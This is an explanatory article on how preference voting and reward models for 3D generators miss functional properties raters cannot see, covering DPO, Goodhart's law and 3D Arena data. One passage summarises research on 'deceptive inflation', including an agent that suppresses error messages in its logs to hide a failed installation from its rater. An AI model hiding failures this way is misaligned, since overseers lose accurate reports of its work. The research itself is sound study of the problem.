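# Preference Feedback and the Functional Requirements Raters Cannot See

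## What preference feedback records and what an artifact must do

Preference feedback is a way of ranking and training generative models, the AI systems that produce text, images, 3D objects or programs. A rater, who may be a person or a model standing in for one, compares two outputs made for the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices, use them to rank models, and train new models to produce more of what raters picked. The method became standard for chatbots, and researchers have since applied it to artifacts, which are generated things that someone means to use, such as a cup, a machine part or a piece of software. Raters judge an artifact by what they see on a screen, which may not show much of what the artifact has to do.

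A user asks a 3D generator for "a blue ceramic mug with a leaf pattern". The generator returns a mesh, a surface made of joined polygons, which a website displays as a slowly turning picture. A rater can see that the outline is right for a mug, the glaze is blue, the leaves follow the curve of the side, the handle joins the body at both ends, and nothing floats in mid-air. But the rater cannot tell how thick the wall is or whether a 3D printer could make the mug. If the camera circles at table height, the rater also cannot tell whether the mug has a cavity, or whether the cavity is open at the top.

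*InstructMesh* (Faruqi, Hradilak and colleagues, 2026) opens with such a fault, a generated mug with its lid sealed shut. A teapot is harder still. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functionalizing AI-Generated 3D Shapes via Interior Geometry Construction* that its body needs a hollow, its spout needs a channel into that hollow, and its handle should stay solid. A working teapot and a solid lump shaped like one can look the same from outside.

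The questions that raters answer also matter. In *3DGen-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025), raters watch three 360-degree videos of each object, showing it in colour, as a bare shape, and with colours that encode the direction each patch of surface faces. They then vote on the plausibility of the shape, its fineness of detail, the quality of the texture, the fit between texture and shape, and the match with the prompt. Plausibility comes closest to function, but the faults listed under it, such as distorted faces and floating fragments, are ones anyone can see. In *Preference Score Distillation* (2026), raters compare videos for appearance, 3D structure, match with the text, and overall preference. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) deliberately gives voters almost no guidance, so that they apply whatever criteria they like. Raters in these three studies are not told to consider whether the object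 would work.

### From comparisons to scores

Researchers ask for comparisons partly because people find comparing easier than scoring. Zhang and colleagues collected both comparisons and scores. They had trouble keeping absolute scores consistent even with detailed instructions, and they required annotators to rank all the objects for a prompt before scoring any.

The usual tool for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a number r, its score, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

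P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose mug A has a score of 2 and mug B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. It would win about 95 with a gap of 3, and 50 with no gap. In practice the scores are unknown, so the gap between them is estimated from the votes. If 73 voters in 100 pick A, the gap that fits best is ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1.

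Public leaderboards often convert these scores to Elo points, the scale used in chess. *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies r by 400/ln 10, so one unit of r becomes about 174 points. A lead of 100 points then means winning about 64% of the time.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. A score of 2 therefore means that a mug tends to beat mugs with lower scores, not that it is any good. If both mugs leak, one of them can still win. Some voting sites offer a "both bad" button, but Gao and colleagues count a "both bad" vote as half a win for each side, the same as a tie, so the ranking doesn't show that the voter rejected both.

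According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, r stands for whatever aspects of the output the annotator uses to judge it. If raters judge by glaze and outline, r measures glaze and outline, and the formula has no separate term to record that A works and B doesn't.

Votes exist only for outputs that somebody has compared. To score new ones, developers train a reward model, a network that takes in an output and returns a single number. It is usually an existing network with a small extra layer on the end. For each pair in the training data, the developers compute

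loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjust the network to make the loss smaller. If the network scores the chosen output one unit above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it has them the wrong way round by one unit, the loss is 1.31. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DreamReward*, built a reward model of this kind for 3D objects. Annotators marked images of each object from 1 to 6 for match with the prompt, overall quality and consistency between views, and the resulting rankings supplied about 25,000 pairs. The generating procedure then shapes each new object partly so as to raise the reward model's score.

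A reward model thus replaces the rater, and it may have less information than the rater did. The scoring model of Zhang and colleagues receives renderings from four sides, whereas people had watched the object make a full turn. In *DreamDPO* (2025), a model trained to predict people's taste in images scores 120 renderings of one object, and the average becomes the object's score. More renderings do not necessarily help, since all 120 would show only the outside of a mug with a sealed lid.

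Language-model developers commonly put a reward model to work through reinforcement learning: the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the generator towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO, which trains the generator on the pairs directly. It needs a frozen copy of the generator as it was before training, called the reference. For a winner w and a loser l produced for the same prompt,

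loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

Here π(w) is the probability that the generator in training produces w, π_ref(w) is the same probability for the reference, and β controls how closely the generator stays to the reference. The two are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the bracket becomes ln 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63. Training makes winners more likely and losers less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the generator still has in the wrong order.

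Rafailov and colleagues also use the Bradley–Terry model. They start from the reinforcement-learning objective, derive the optimal generator for a given reward, and then solve for the reward in terms of that generator. The reward equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every output to a given prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so there is no separate reward model to train.

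Many 3D generators use diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The probability that such a generator produces a given object is hard to compute, so *DSO* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses an adapted loss, first developed for image generators, that compares how accurately the generator and the reference remove noise from the winner and from the loser. It also replaces the human voter with a physics simulator that labels each object as standing or falling, and an object that stands beats one that falls. The mathematics of DPO doesn't depend on who or what picked the winner, so the same training can improve looks or function, depending on where the pairs come from.

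### Requirements, checks and gates

Engineers start by writing down an artifact's functional requirements, the things it must do or withstand, each stated so that the artifact either meets it or doesn't. In its systems engineering guidance, NASA uses the term more narrowly, for what functions a product must perform, and uses "performance requirement" for how well it must perform them. The broad sense covers both, because a mug that holds water for only four seconds has in some sense performed the function of holding water.

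NASA's worked example is a device that steers a rocket by swivelling its engine. The initial statement is that the device shall control the vehicle about two axes, which nobody could test as written. The engineers then specify that the device shall swivel the engine by up to 9 degrees, give or take 0.1, and exert a force of 40,000 pounds, give or take 500. Engineers use a companion NASA checklist to check that they can verify every requirement by testing, demonstrating, inspecting or analysing the product. The checklist also lists words to avoid because nobody can verify them, including "safe", "robust", "easy" and "adequate".

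By that standard, "the mug shall hold 300 millilitres of water at 95 °C for an hour without leaking" is a requirement, but "the mug shall be sturdy" is not. Engineering design also distinguishes demands from wishes, and the leaf pattern would normally be a wish.

Three more terms follow from this.

- A hidden property is one that bears on function and that the rater's view of the artifact does not reveal. The thickness of the mug's wall is an example.
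- A check is a procedure (a measurement, a simulation or a test) that establishes whether an artifact meets a stated requirement. Software can measure the wall at many points of the mesh, or somebody can print the mug and pour hot water into it.
- A gate is a check that the artifact must pass before any other merit counts.

A gate excludes any artifact that fails it, whereas high marks elsewhere can make up for failing an ordinary criterion. Suppose mugs are marked out of ten for looks, detail and holding water. A pretty mug that leaks gets 9, 9 and 0, an average of 6, and beats a plain mug that doesn't leak and gets 4, 3 and 10, an average of 5.7. A gate on holding water would exclude the pretty mug before anyone compared looks. In Gao and colleagues' arena, models write scripts for the 3D program Blender, and only scripts that run and produce a mesh go to a vote. This gate establishes that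 there is an object to look at, but doesn't test what the object can do.

### Why a rater misses a property

Sometimes the display does not show the property at all. A video of the outside of a closed mug gives no information about its inside, although the mesh may well include the inner surface. More raters, or more careful ones, would not supply that information.

In other cases raters could see the property on the screen but do not look. Gao and colleagues let voters turn and zoom each object, and they keep a notice on the page telling voters to do so from several angles, because some faults appear only from particular viewpoints. A voter who decides after a glance at the front will miss a hole in the back. Ebert's site lets voters switch from the ordinary picture to a wireframe, which draws the edges of the polygons, and it shows each object's polygon count, but voters can ignore both.

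Some properties appear only in use. A mug handle can look right and have exactly the shape its designer wanted, yet snap the first time someone lifts the full mug. Looking at the mesh can't rule this out, because whether the handle holds depends on the load, the heat and the material. *Shaping Realities* (Faruqi, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a splint for an injured thumb, which must be rigid enough for the thumb to heal. Restyling the outer surface can weaken the whole splint even if the inner surface, which touches the skin, is unchanged. Finite element analysis, which divides a solid into small elements and computes the stress and deformation across them, can predict such a failure, but setting it up takes software skills and a knowledge of structures that most hobbyists lack.

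These cases need different remedies. A cutaway picture helps when the display leaves the property out. Better instructions, or a separate question about the property, may help when raters overlook it. If the property appears only in use, someone has to test for it. A single feature can need all of these remedies. The thickness of the mug's wall is hidden in a side view and easy to overlook in a view from above, and only a test with hot tea or a good simulation will show whether two millimetres is enough.

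So whether a property is hidden depends on both the display and the rater. Cura, Ultimaker's program for preparing models for printing, has an X-ray view that makes the object translucent and marks detected errors in red. Someone using it could notice missing or unwanted geometry that an ordinary picture conceals, though Ultimaker warns that the view does not show every type of error or guarantee a correct model. A display can also remove information on purpose. Gao and colleagues paint every object the same grey so that voters judge only its shape.

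Small choices of viewpoint can determine what a rater can judge. *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark for parts made with computer-aided design (CAD), includes a pass-or-fail rubric for a printed container, under which the judge estimates wall thickness from what is visible at the top opening. A judge who sees the rim can fail a paper-thin wall, but can't tell from that view whether the wall is equally thick halfway down.

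What raters notice also depends on whether they have relevant expertise. Someone who prints objects for a living might notice, in the rotating picture of the mug, an overhang that will sag. Zhang and colleagues supplemented their public voters with 47 professional annotators, whom they instructed in detail and monitored. But these annotators voted on the same five criteria as everyone else, and skill in applying those criteria is different from knowing how to make a mug. When the rater is a model, it may receive different information from human raters. In one setup that Gao and colleagues tried, the model receives four still pictures of an object that human voters could turn at will. In another, it receives no picture and reads the script that built the object, which may state the thickness of a wall as a number.

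## What happens to properties that the rating leaves out

If raters cannot see whether a mug's handle will hold, their votes do not directly reward strong or weak handles. Training on those votes sometimes leaves handle strength unchanged, but choosing by looks can also make handles stronger or weaker. The effect depends on whether stronger handles tend to look better or worse in the designs on offer, and on whether strength and looks compete for the same resources.

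### Picking from a batch

Suppose half of a generator's mug designs have thin walls and work 30% of the time, while the other half have thick walls and work 90% of the time. A random design works 60% of the time. A rater who finds thin walls elegant now looks at 8 designs and picks one. The pick has a thick wall only if all 8 designs do, which happens once in 256 tries, so the chance that it works is

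(255/256) × 0.3 + (1/256) × 0.9 ≈ 0.302

or about 30%. The rater would have done twice as well with closed eyes.

In this example, looks and function are opposed. If the rater instead preferred blue glaze, and blue were equally common on thin and thick mugs, looks and function would be independent, and the chosen mug would work 60% of the time regardless of batch size. If the rater liked thick walls because they look solid, looks and function would be aligned, and the chosen mug would work about 90% of the time.

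| Designs to choose from | Opposed (likes thin walls) | Independent (likes blue glaze) | Aligned (likes thick walls) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% | 86% |
| 8 | 30% | 60% | 90% |

When raters tend to prefer designs that do worse on a requirement they cannot see, giving them more designs to choose from does harm, unless something other than their visual judgment removes the weak designs first.

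Developers can also keep the outputs that pass a test and train the generator to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact formula for the change in true performance when the test is only a stand-in for the real goal. As a multiple of the gain from using the real goal, that change equals the correlation between the stand-in and the goal, times the ratio of how sharply each separates the options. If the correlation is zero, true performance doesn't change. In the mug example, keeping only the mugs that work would leave one thin mug for every three thick ones, and 75% of the new mugs would work, a gain of 15 points. Keeping only thin mugs would instead lose 30 points, twice that gain, because the correlation is −1 and thinness separates the designs twice as sharply as working does.

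How a rated property relates to an unrated one is an empirical question for each pair. In one set of generated objects, for instance, shape accuracy and stability showed no correlation. The relation can also change as selection gets stricter. Raters who like a fine, even wall may well pick the better-made mugs from an ordinary batch, but pick mugs with walls so thin that they break easily from a batch of ten thousand.

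This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very wrong. If the gap between measure and goal follows a normal distribution, their correlation shrinks slowly towards zero as the measure rises. If the gap follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the correlation can turn negative. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the usual assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and find that the kind of effect stays the same when extreme values of both error and goal are rare. A correlation measured on ordinary mugs is therefore weak evidence about the highest-rated ones.

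### When looks and function share a budget

The thin-wall example assumes that the mugs raters like are the ones that fail. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) suggests that appeal and durability can be expected to conflict even when nobody prefers flimsy things, because the qualities people want compete for limited resources.

Their model describes the world by L attributes. Utility, U, rises with every attribute, and so does a cost function, C. Only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer cannot write down everything that matters, so the machine maximizes a proxy for utility that rises with only some of the attributes.

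A mug is made from 300 grams of clay, which can go into the wall or into a raised leaf pattern, and raters see only the leaves. If the wall is thicker than the minimum, moving a gram of clay from the wall to the leaves makes a mug that raters like better. The process can therefore settle only when the wall is as thin as it can be. This argument proves the paper's first theorem, which is that if optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum.

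Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that pushing an unrated property to its minimum need not be bad. If nobody can form the clay thinner than 5 millimetres, and 5 millimetres is plenty, even the thinnest possible wall is good enough.

Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If no value can go below zero, maximizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, so a team that stopped watching early would conclude that the proxy worked.

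The second theorem concerns how bad things can get. Utility eventually falls below any level u, however low, if two conditions hold:

- For every u, the states that are affordable and have utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor for the loss to go that deep.

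In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth replies that compactness is the wrong condition. In Neth's example, utility is x + y, where the features x and y cannot be negative and must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Utility then falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is (2, 2), even though compactness holds in both cases. The condition also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things get. This exclusion matters for artifacts, because a mug that falls apart is worthless and may scald someone, but it is hard to see it as boundlessly bad.

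Neth's preferred condition, Actual Balance, is that some unmentioned feature is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. When the condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing. The mug meets it if a mug with the thinnest possible wall, however lovely its leaves, would be worse than what the generator makes now. That is probably true if the current mugs are sound, but if they already leak, there is little soundness to lose and the leaves are a gain. Neither paper's result shows how fast the decline happens, so a developer who stops early may never reach it.

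Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider holding the unmentioned attributes constant. If wall thickness is held constant, a gain in the proxy is a gain in utility, provided that the proxy weighs the remaining attributes correctly. Neth objects that holding the unmentioned attributes constant requires measuring them, and people use proxies because measuring is hard. This objection is strong for community well-being but much weaker for wall thickness, which software can measure.

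Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion. They build on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result in economics that workers with several duties shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, a model divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, partly according to the evaluation and partly according to what the designer wants. Suppose looks and strength matter equally to the designer, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. Suppose also that the evaluation covers only looks and has as much influence on the model as the designer's wishes do. Looks then have an effective weight of 1 and strength has a weight of 0.5, so the model puts 80% of its effort into looks and 20% into strength. The designer would have wanted an even split.

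Strength gets less effort than is ideal, but it may still get more than before. If the generator started with 20 units of effort, split evenly, and now puts 20 of its 100 units into strength, the effort on strength has doubled from 10 to 20. Strength can therefore improve as the generator becomes more capable, even if raters never consider it.

### When nothing forces a trade-off

A 3D generator has no fixed supply of clay. It may have a limit on the number of polygons or on how much it can learn, which could play the same role, but that has to be shown case by case. Many hidden properties can be added without changing anything a rater would notice. Opening the sealed top of a mug, for example, changes nothing in a view from table height. The argument about shaving a gram off the wall then does not apply, and the votes favor neither an open top nor a sealed one.

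What happens instead depends on what the generator did before. One that learned from models of real mugs may well make openings because real mugs have them. Training methods such as DPO also keep the generator close to that starting point. In the optimal generator that Rafailov and colleagues derived, the probability of a design is proportional to

π_ref × e^(r/β)

with π_ref, r and β as in the DPO formula. Two designs with equal scores therefore keep the same odds relative to each other. If 70% of the mugs with a certain appearance had openings before training, 70% of them have openings afterwards.

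This protection is weaker if looks and function are opposed. In the earlier example of thin and thick mugs, if thin ones win 73% of the votes, the gap in r is one unit. With β at 1, the share of thin mugs then rises from 50% to 73%, and the share of mugs that work falls from 60% to 46%. With β at 0.1, nearly all the mugs are thin and 30% work. The generator can do this damage without changing much, because thin mugs were already common.

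*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds the same thing in an example with five possible outputs. One proxy scores bad but rare outputs too highly. Under flexible optimization, true quality rises to 0.67 and later drops to 0.40, while a method with limited freedom to change the outputs ends at 0.60. When another proxy scores an already common output too highly, quality falls from the start, and even the limited method can end at 0.04.

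Asking raters about every property would only partly help, according to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that include everything people care about but give those things the wrong relative weights. Suppose a mug's true value is twice its strength plus its ornament, the proxy is its strength plus twice its ornament, and the squares of strength and ornament can add up to at most 100. The mug that scores highest on the proxy then has four-fifths of the true value of the best possible mug.

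The loss can be far larger. Cross and colleagues prove that every state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse maximizes some proxy of this kind. In their restaurant example, one such state is serving as many meals as possible with no regard for whether customers enjoy them. They don't prove that training is likely to produce such a proxy.

As a precaution, they suggest limiting optimization, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. This helps when the problems occur at the extremes. It doesn't help in the thin-wall example, where a random pick from the top-rated half is still thin-walled and works 30% of the time.

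### Votes based on a partial view

Raters also make guesses about what they cannot see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, build these guesses into the usual model of preferences. In their model the rater sees an observation, such as a picture or a log file, and has beliefs about which true states might lie behind it. Leaving aside a constant for how consistently the rater chooses,

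P(A beats B) = σ(V(A) − V(B))

where V is the average value of the possible states, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Standard training treats the votes as judgments of the true state. What it learns is V, or how good the thing looks to someone with the rater's beliefs.

Suppose a picture fits both a mug with a sound handle and a mug with a cracked one, and the rater thinks the handle is sound with probability 0.8. If a sound mug is worth 10 and a cracked one 0, then V is 8. But V is also 8 if a sound mug is worth 5 and a cracked one 20, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. A rater with those perverse values would cast the same votes. Neither more votes nor perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs would reveal the difference.

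Lang and colleagues prove a general version. Two value functions fit the same votes if they differ only by a constant plus a term that averages to zero, under the rater's beliefs, for every observation. They study tasks that unfold in steps, where the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the steps, and this structure sometimes provides enough extra information to determine the values. Raters judge a finished mug only once, so there are no steps to add up. If two mugs with different insides produce the same picture, some of the ambiguity always remains. It would remain even if the reward model took the whole mesh as input, because the votes do not determine how the model should score the inside.

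The paper defines two faults that can follow, both relative to the best possible behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the system makes the rater overestimate it more and gets a higher score. The definition refers only to the rater's errors, so it doesn't require intent. In overjustification, the system makes the rater underestimate it less, but its true value falls. For example, a mug might have a notch cut in its rim so that raters can see how thick the wall is. This would be overjustification if the notch made the mug worse.

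If training on partial views yields a system that is best by V but not truly best, and the truly best system is not best by V, then at least one of these faults must occur. The proof compares how far each system's apparent value exceeds its true value. Suppose the truly best mug is worth 8 but looks worth 7, and the mug that wins the votes is worth 5 but looks worth 9. The excess is −1 for the first mug and +4 for the second. It can increase only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both, and here both happen. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Lang and colleagues argue that it also covers DPO, because DPO fits the same votes.

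In their first example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped that step or hid a failure, and a rater who is not suspicious enough teaches the agent to hide failures. In the second example, a successful installation of NumPy, a Python library, leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on long messages, which the rater dislikes. The agent learns to produce the long messages anyway if the rater distrusts a silent log, and to skip the installation if the rater trusts one too much.

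In simulations, Lang and colleagues told the learning procedure what an artificial rater could see and what it believed. The procedure then learned the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard training had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck because the rater's votes did not determine the answer. Real raters would be harder to model. The theory assumes that people calculate average values over every possible state, which they don't, and Lang and colleagues themselves consider this assumption optimistic.

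The rater's beliefs can therefore matter as much as what the rater can see. If the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, the gap between apparent and true value would disappear on average. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which researchers shifted people's preferences by first influencing what they believed about an agent's abilities. Telling raters that thin mugs usually break might change some votes in the same way, but it would not help them tell a sound thin mug from a weak one.

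Showing raters the whole object would not always be enough. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem arises whenever raters are seriously uncertain, including about what will happen later, such as whether a mug's handle will hold when the mug is full.

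## Human votes on 3D models and generators trained on them

3D Arena, the site where Ebert collects preferences about generated 3D objects, had received 123,243 votes from 8,096 people by 30 May 2025. The median voter cast eight votes. The votes covered 19 generators and, by Ebert's account, were the largest collection of their kind.

Each contest starts from one of 100 AI-generated test pictures, each showing a single object with the background removed. Ebert did not screen them for physical plausibility, since users upload doubtful pictures too. Two generators each turn the picture into a 3D object, and the voter sees the results side by side. The voter can rotate them, zoom in, and switch to the wireframe, and learns which generators made them only after voting. Ebert doesn't report how many people opened the wireframe, so we can't tell from the votes which people inspected the polygons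 and didn't care, and which never looked.

Ebert checks for fraud by comparing each user's votes with the consensus and flagging accounts that deviate too far. The test flagged 31 accounts, too few to matter much. But a user who consistently chose the printable object over the prettier one would also look fraudulent after enough votes.

### Splats, meshes and texture

Most generators on the site produce meshes, but three produce Gaussian splats, which are clouds of soft-edged, partly transparent coloured blobs that a viewer program blends into a picture. Splats can look very good, but they have no surface for software to slice into printable layers or measure for thickness, so anyone who wants to print one must first convert it to a mesh. Ebert notes that splats also need much more computing power and work poorly with animation, editing and existing 3D software.

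Voters nevertheless preferred them slightly. The Elo formula converts a lead of d points into an expected share of wins, 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which gives these figures:

| Comparison | Lead in Elo points | Expected wins in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splats over meshes | 16.6 | 52 |
| TRELLIS as splats over TRELLIS as a mesh | 78 | 61 |
| Textured over untextured models | 144.1 | 70 |

The TRELLIS comparison is the most informative because both entries come from the same generator. *ArtReveal* (2026) explains that TRELLIS first determines which cells of a 64 × 64 × 64 grid the object occupies, then computes a short list of numbers for each occupied cell. A decoder turns those numbers into either splats or a mesh. The two entries differ only in this last step and in how the site displays them, yet the splat version, which is harder to edit or print, should win 61 of 100 contests.

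Ebert attributes the 78 points solely to rendering. The site shows splats unlit, so their colours look bright and vivid, but it lights meshes, which puts some parts in shade. This difference probably explains much of the gap, but the decoding differs too, and the mesh may have come out with slightly worse shapes or colours. Showing both versions under the same lighting would help settle this.

The 16.6-point lead is weaker evidence because it is a vote-weighted average over just three splat generators. Two of them are near the top of the table, with 1405 and 1384 points, but the third, LGM, has 1100 points and 61% of the votes. The lead therefore depends heavily on LGM's share of the votes. If every generator counted equally, splats would lead by about 84 points.

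Texture, meaning the colours and patterns on the surface, has the largest effect. Hi3DGen, which produces untextured shapes, still reached 1207 points and scored higher than several textured models, so a good shape can make up for missing colour. The generators also differ in many other ways, and Ebert says controlled studies would be needed to separate the effects of texture and shape.

IM-MA rebuilds meshes from another generator, InstantMesh, with fewer and tidier polygons. Animators value such meshes because they bend cleanly. InstantMesh won 63.8% of its contests and IM-MA won 19.2%. The rebuilt meshes have fewer than 1,000 polygons and lose visual detail, so voters may have objected to the lost detail rather than to the tidier structure, which they may not have noticed. Among the other mesh generators, the correlation between polygon count and preference was 0.147, so polygon count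 explains about 2% of the variation in preference.

### The aesthetic-usability effect

Ebert sees a conflict between what people say they want and what they vote for. Professionals need clean meshes that work in standard software, while the votes favor vivid rendering and color. But Ebert did not ask the voters what they needed. Ebert draws the professional needs from books on computer graphics and animation, and offers only anecdotal evidence that ordinary users share them. Many voters may have wanted something nice to look at, and Ebert accepts that the votes capture real value for that purpose.

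A 3D model can also have a tidy mesh and still not work as an object. For example, an animator might be very pleased with the polygons of a mug that has no opening.

Ebert partly attributes the votes to the aesthetic-usability effect, the tendency to believe that attractive designs are easier to use, whether or not they are. The idea comes from a 1995 experimental paper by Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura on apparent and inherent usability. Ebert adds that people take in color and brightness within about a fifth of a second but need longer for geometric detail, so quick comparisons may favor whatever stands out first.

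This explanation is plausible, but 3D Arena doesn't test it. The effect concerns what people believe about usability, and voters on the site choose only which object they prefer. Somebody who picks the prettier mug may know that it would be worse to drink from. Testing the explanation would require asking voters which mug would work better, then comparing their answers with what happens when people use the mugs. Better information would help voters who mistake beauty for usefulness, but those who are judging only beauty need to be asked a different question.

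The votes can influence generators even if nobody trains on them. According to Ebert, research groups have acknowledged that the rankings affect their development priorities.

### Training on judgments of pictures

*DreamReward*, by Ye and colleagues, was an early attempt to build human preferences directly into 3D generation. Its reward model, Reward3D, learned from 25,000 expert comparisons of images. Annotators judged match with the prompt, quality and consistency between views, but not whether the object would work for its intended use.

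DreamReward constructs each object by gradual optimization. The procedure renders the unfinished object from several directions, adds noise to the pictures, and uses an image generator to predict that noise. The prediction error indicates how to change the object so that its pictures look more like ones the image generator would make. This technique is known as score distillation sampling (SDS). Reward3D then adds a second influence:

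loss = L_SDS − λ · r

Here L_SDS is the loss from the image generator, r is the score from Reward3D, and λ is the weight on that score. Ye and colleagues tried different values of λ on the prompt "A marble bust of a mouse with its mouth open, spewing fire." With λ at zero, the procedure produced the subject without the attributes described in the prompt. With λ fixed at 10,000, the shape tended to collapse. They got good results by varying λ during the run.

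Their first full evaluation is more worrying because the average scores didn't reveal a visible failure. A model-based judge ranked DreamReward first on every criterion, including 3D plausibility. Ye and colleagues noticed only afterwards that the shapes for some prompts had collapsed, so they changed λ and regenerated all 110 objects. A flaw inside an object would have been much harder to catch than this collapse, which anyone who looked could see.

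Thirty people then rated the results from 1 to 6. DreamReward averaged higher than MVDream, the generator it builds on, for match with the prompt (4.88 versus 3.88) and quality (5.03 versus 4.40). It scored slightly lower for consistency between views (5.30 versus 5.38), the criterion most closely tied to geometry.

Ye and colleagues also print some of the reasoning given by the judge, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Comparing two mugs, it chooses one on 3D plausibility for its "proper mug proportions and convincing steaming effect" and criticizes the other for having no steam. Steam affects how a picture looks but is not evidence that a mug holds liquid.

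### Training on judgments of meshes

Zou, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *DreamCS* that rewards learned from 2D images have a built-in bias. An object can look right from some angles and wrong from others, and a model that scores images may reward the good views and miss the flaw. A common result is the Janus problem, named after the two-faced Roman god. An animal has a face on both the front and the back of its head, and each face looks fine in its own image.

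They support this with two automatic scores, ImageReward and VisionReward, both from models trained on human preferences about images. Reward3D is adapted from ImageReward. Adding Reward3D to MVDream raised the ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.95, but raised VisionReward only from −3.30 to −3.13. The alternative reward that Zou and colleagues propose raised ImageReward less, from −0.52 to −0.43, and VisionReward more, from −3.30 to −2.10. The two scores use different scales, so gains on one can't be compared with gains on the other. Within each score, though, the pattern matches Goodhart's law, with the largest gain on the measure closest to the one that guided generation.

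Their own reward model, RewardCS, takes a mesh as input instead of pictures. It divides the mesh into 256 patches of 64 triangles, and describes each triangle by features such as its area, its angles and the direction it faces. In an expanded version that Zou, Xia and colleagues (2026) published under the same title, the training set contains more than 30,000 meshes. A language model adapted for 3D work, Llama-Mesh, first scored each mesh from 0 to 5 on three criteria:

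- how well it matches the description
- how plausible and realistic its 3D structure is
- how complete its geometry is

Llama-Mesh tended to score meshes too high. Human annotators therefore used the same criteria to rescore every mesh that had received more than 2 points, viewing each one in a panel where they could rotate the object and zoom in or out. Meshes with at least 4 points formed the preferred group, and those with 3.5 or less formed the dispreferred group.

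These are scores for separate objects, not comparisons between two objects made for the same prompt, so the usual Bradley–Terry training does not apply. RewardCS instead learns to predict each score while keeping the two groups apart in its internal representation. If p and q are the distributions of the two groups, training increases the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence

D(p, q) = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² · ∫q²) ]

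which is zero when the groups coincide and grows as they overlap less. Suppose there are only two regions, and 90% of the good meshes are in the first and 90% of the bad ones in the second. Then ∫pq becomes 0.18, the other two integrals become 0.82 each, and D is about 3.0. Zou and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, this divergence approaches the value that paired data would have given. The proof says nothing about whether the annotators' scores were right.

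To test the method, they asked 30 people to rate objects from 0 to 5, and ran a separate study with 60 people to find the share of objects with Janus faults. The results for MVDream were:

| Reward added to MVDream | Objects with Janus faults | 3D plausibility | Match with the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 2.87 | 2.90 |
| Reward3D (pictures) | 44% | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| DreamDPO (pictures) | 43% | 3.19 | 3.15 |
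| RewardCS (meshes) | 30% | 3.72 | 3.21 |
| Reward3D and RewardCS | 28% | 3.51 | 3.41 |

The mesh-based reward clearly improved shape the most. In the table, both picture-based rewards also reduced Janus faults, though by less, which weakens the claim that they cause such faults. Their bias seems to be that they miss many of the faults the generator already makes. Adding Reward3D to RewardCS improved the match with the text but lowered plausibility, which looks like a mild trade-off, although the differences are small.

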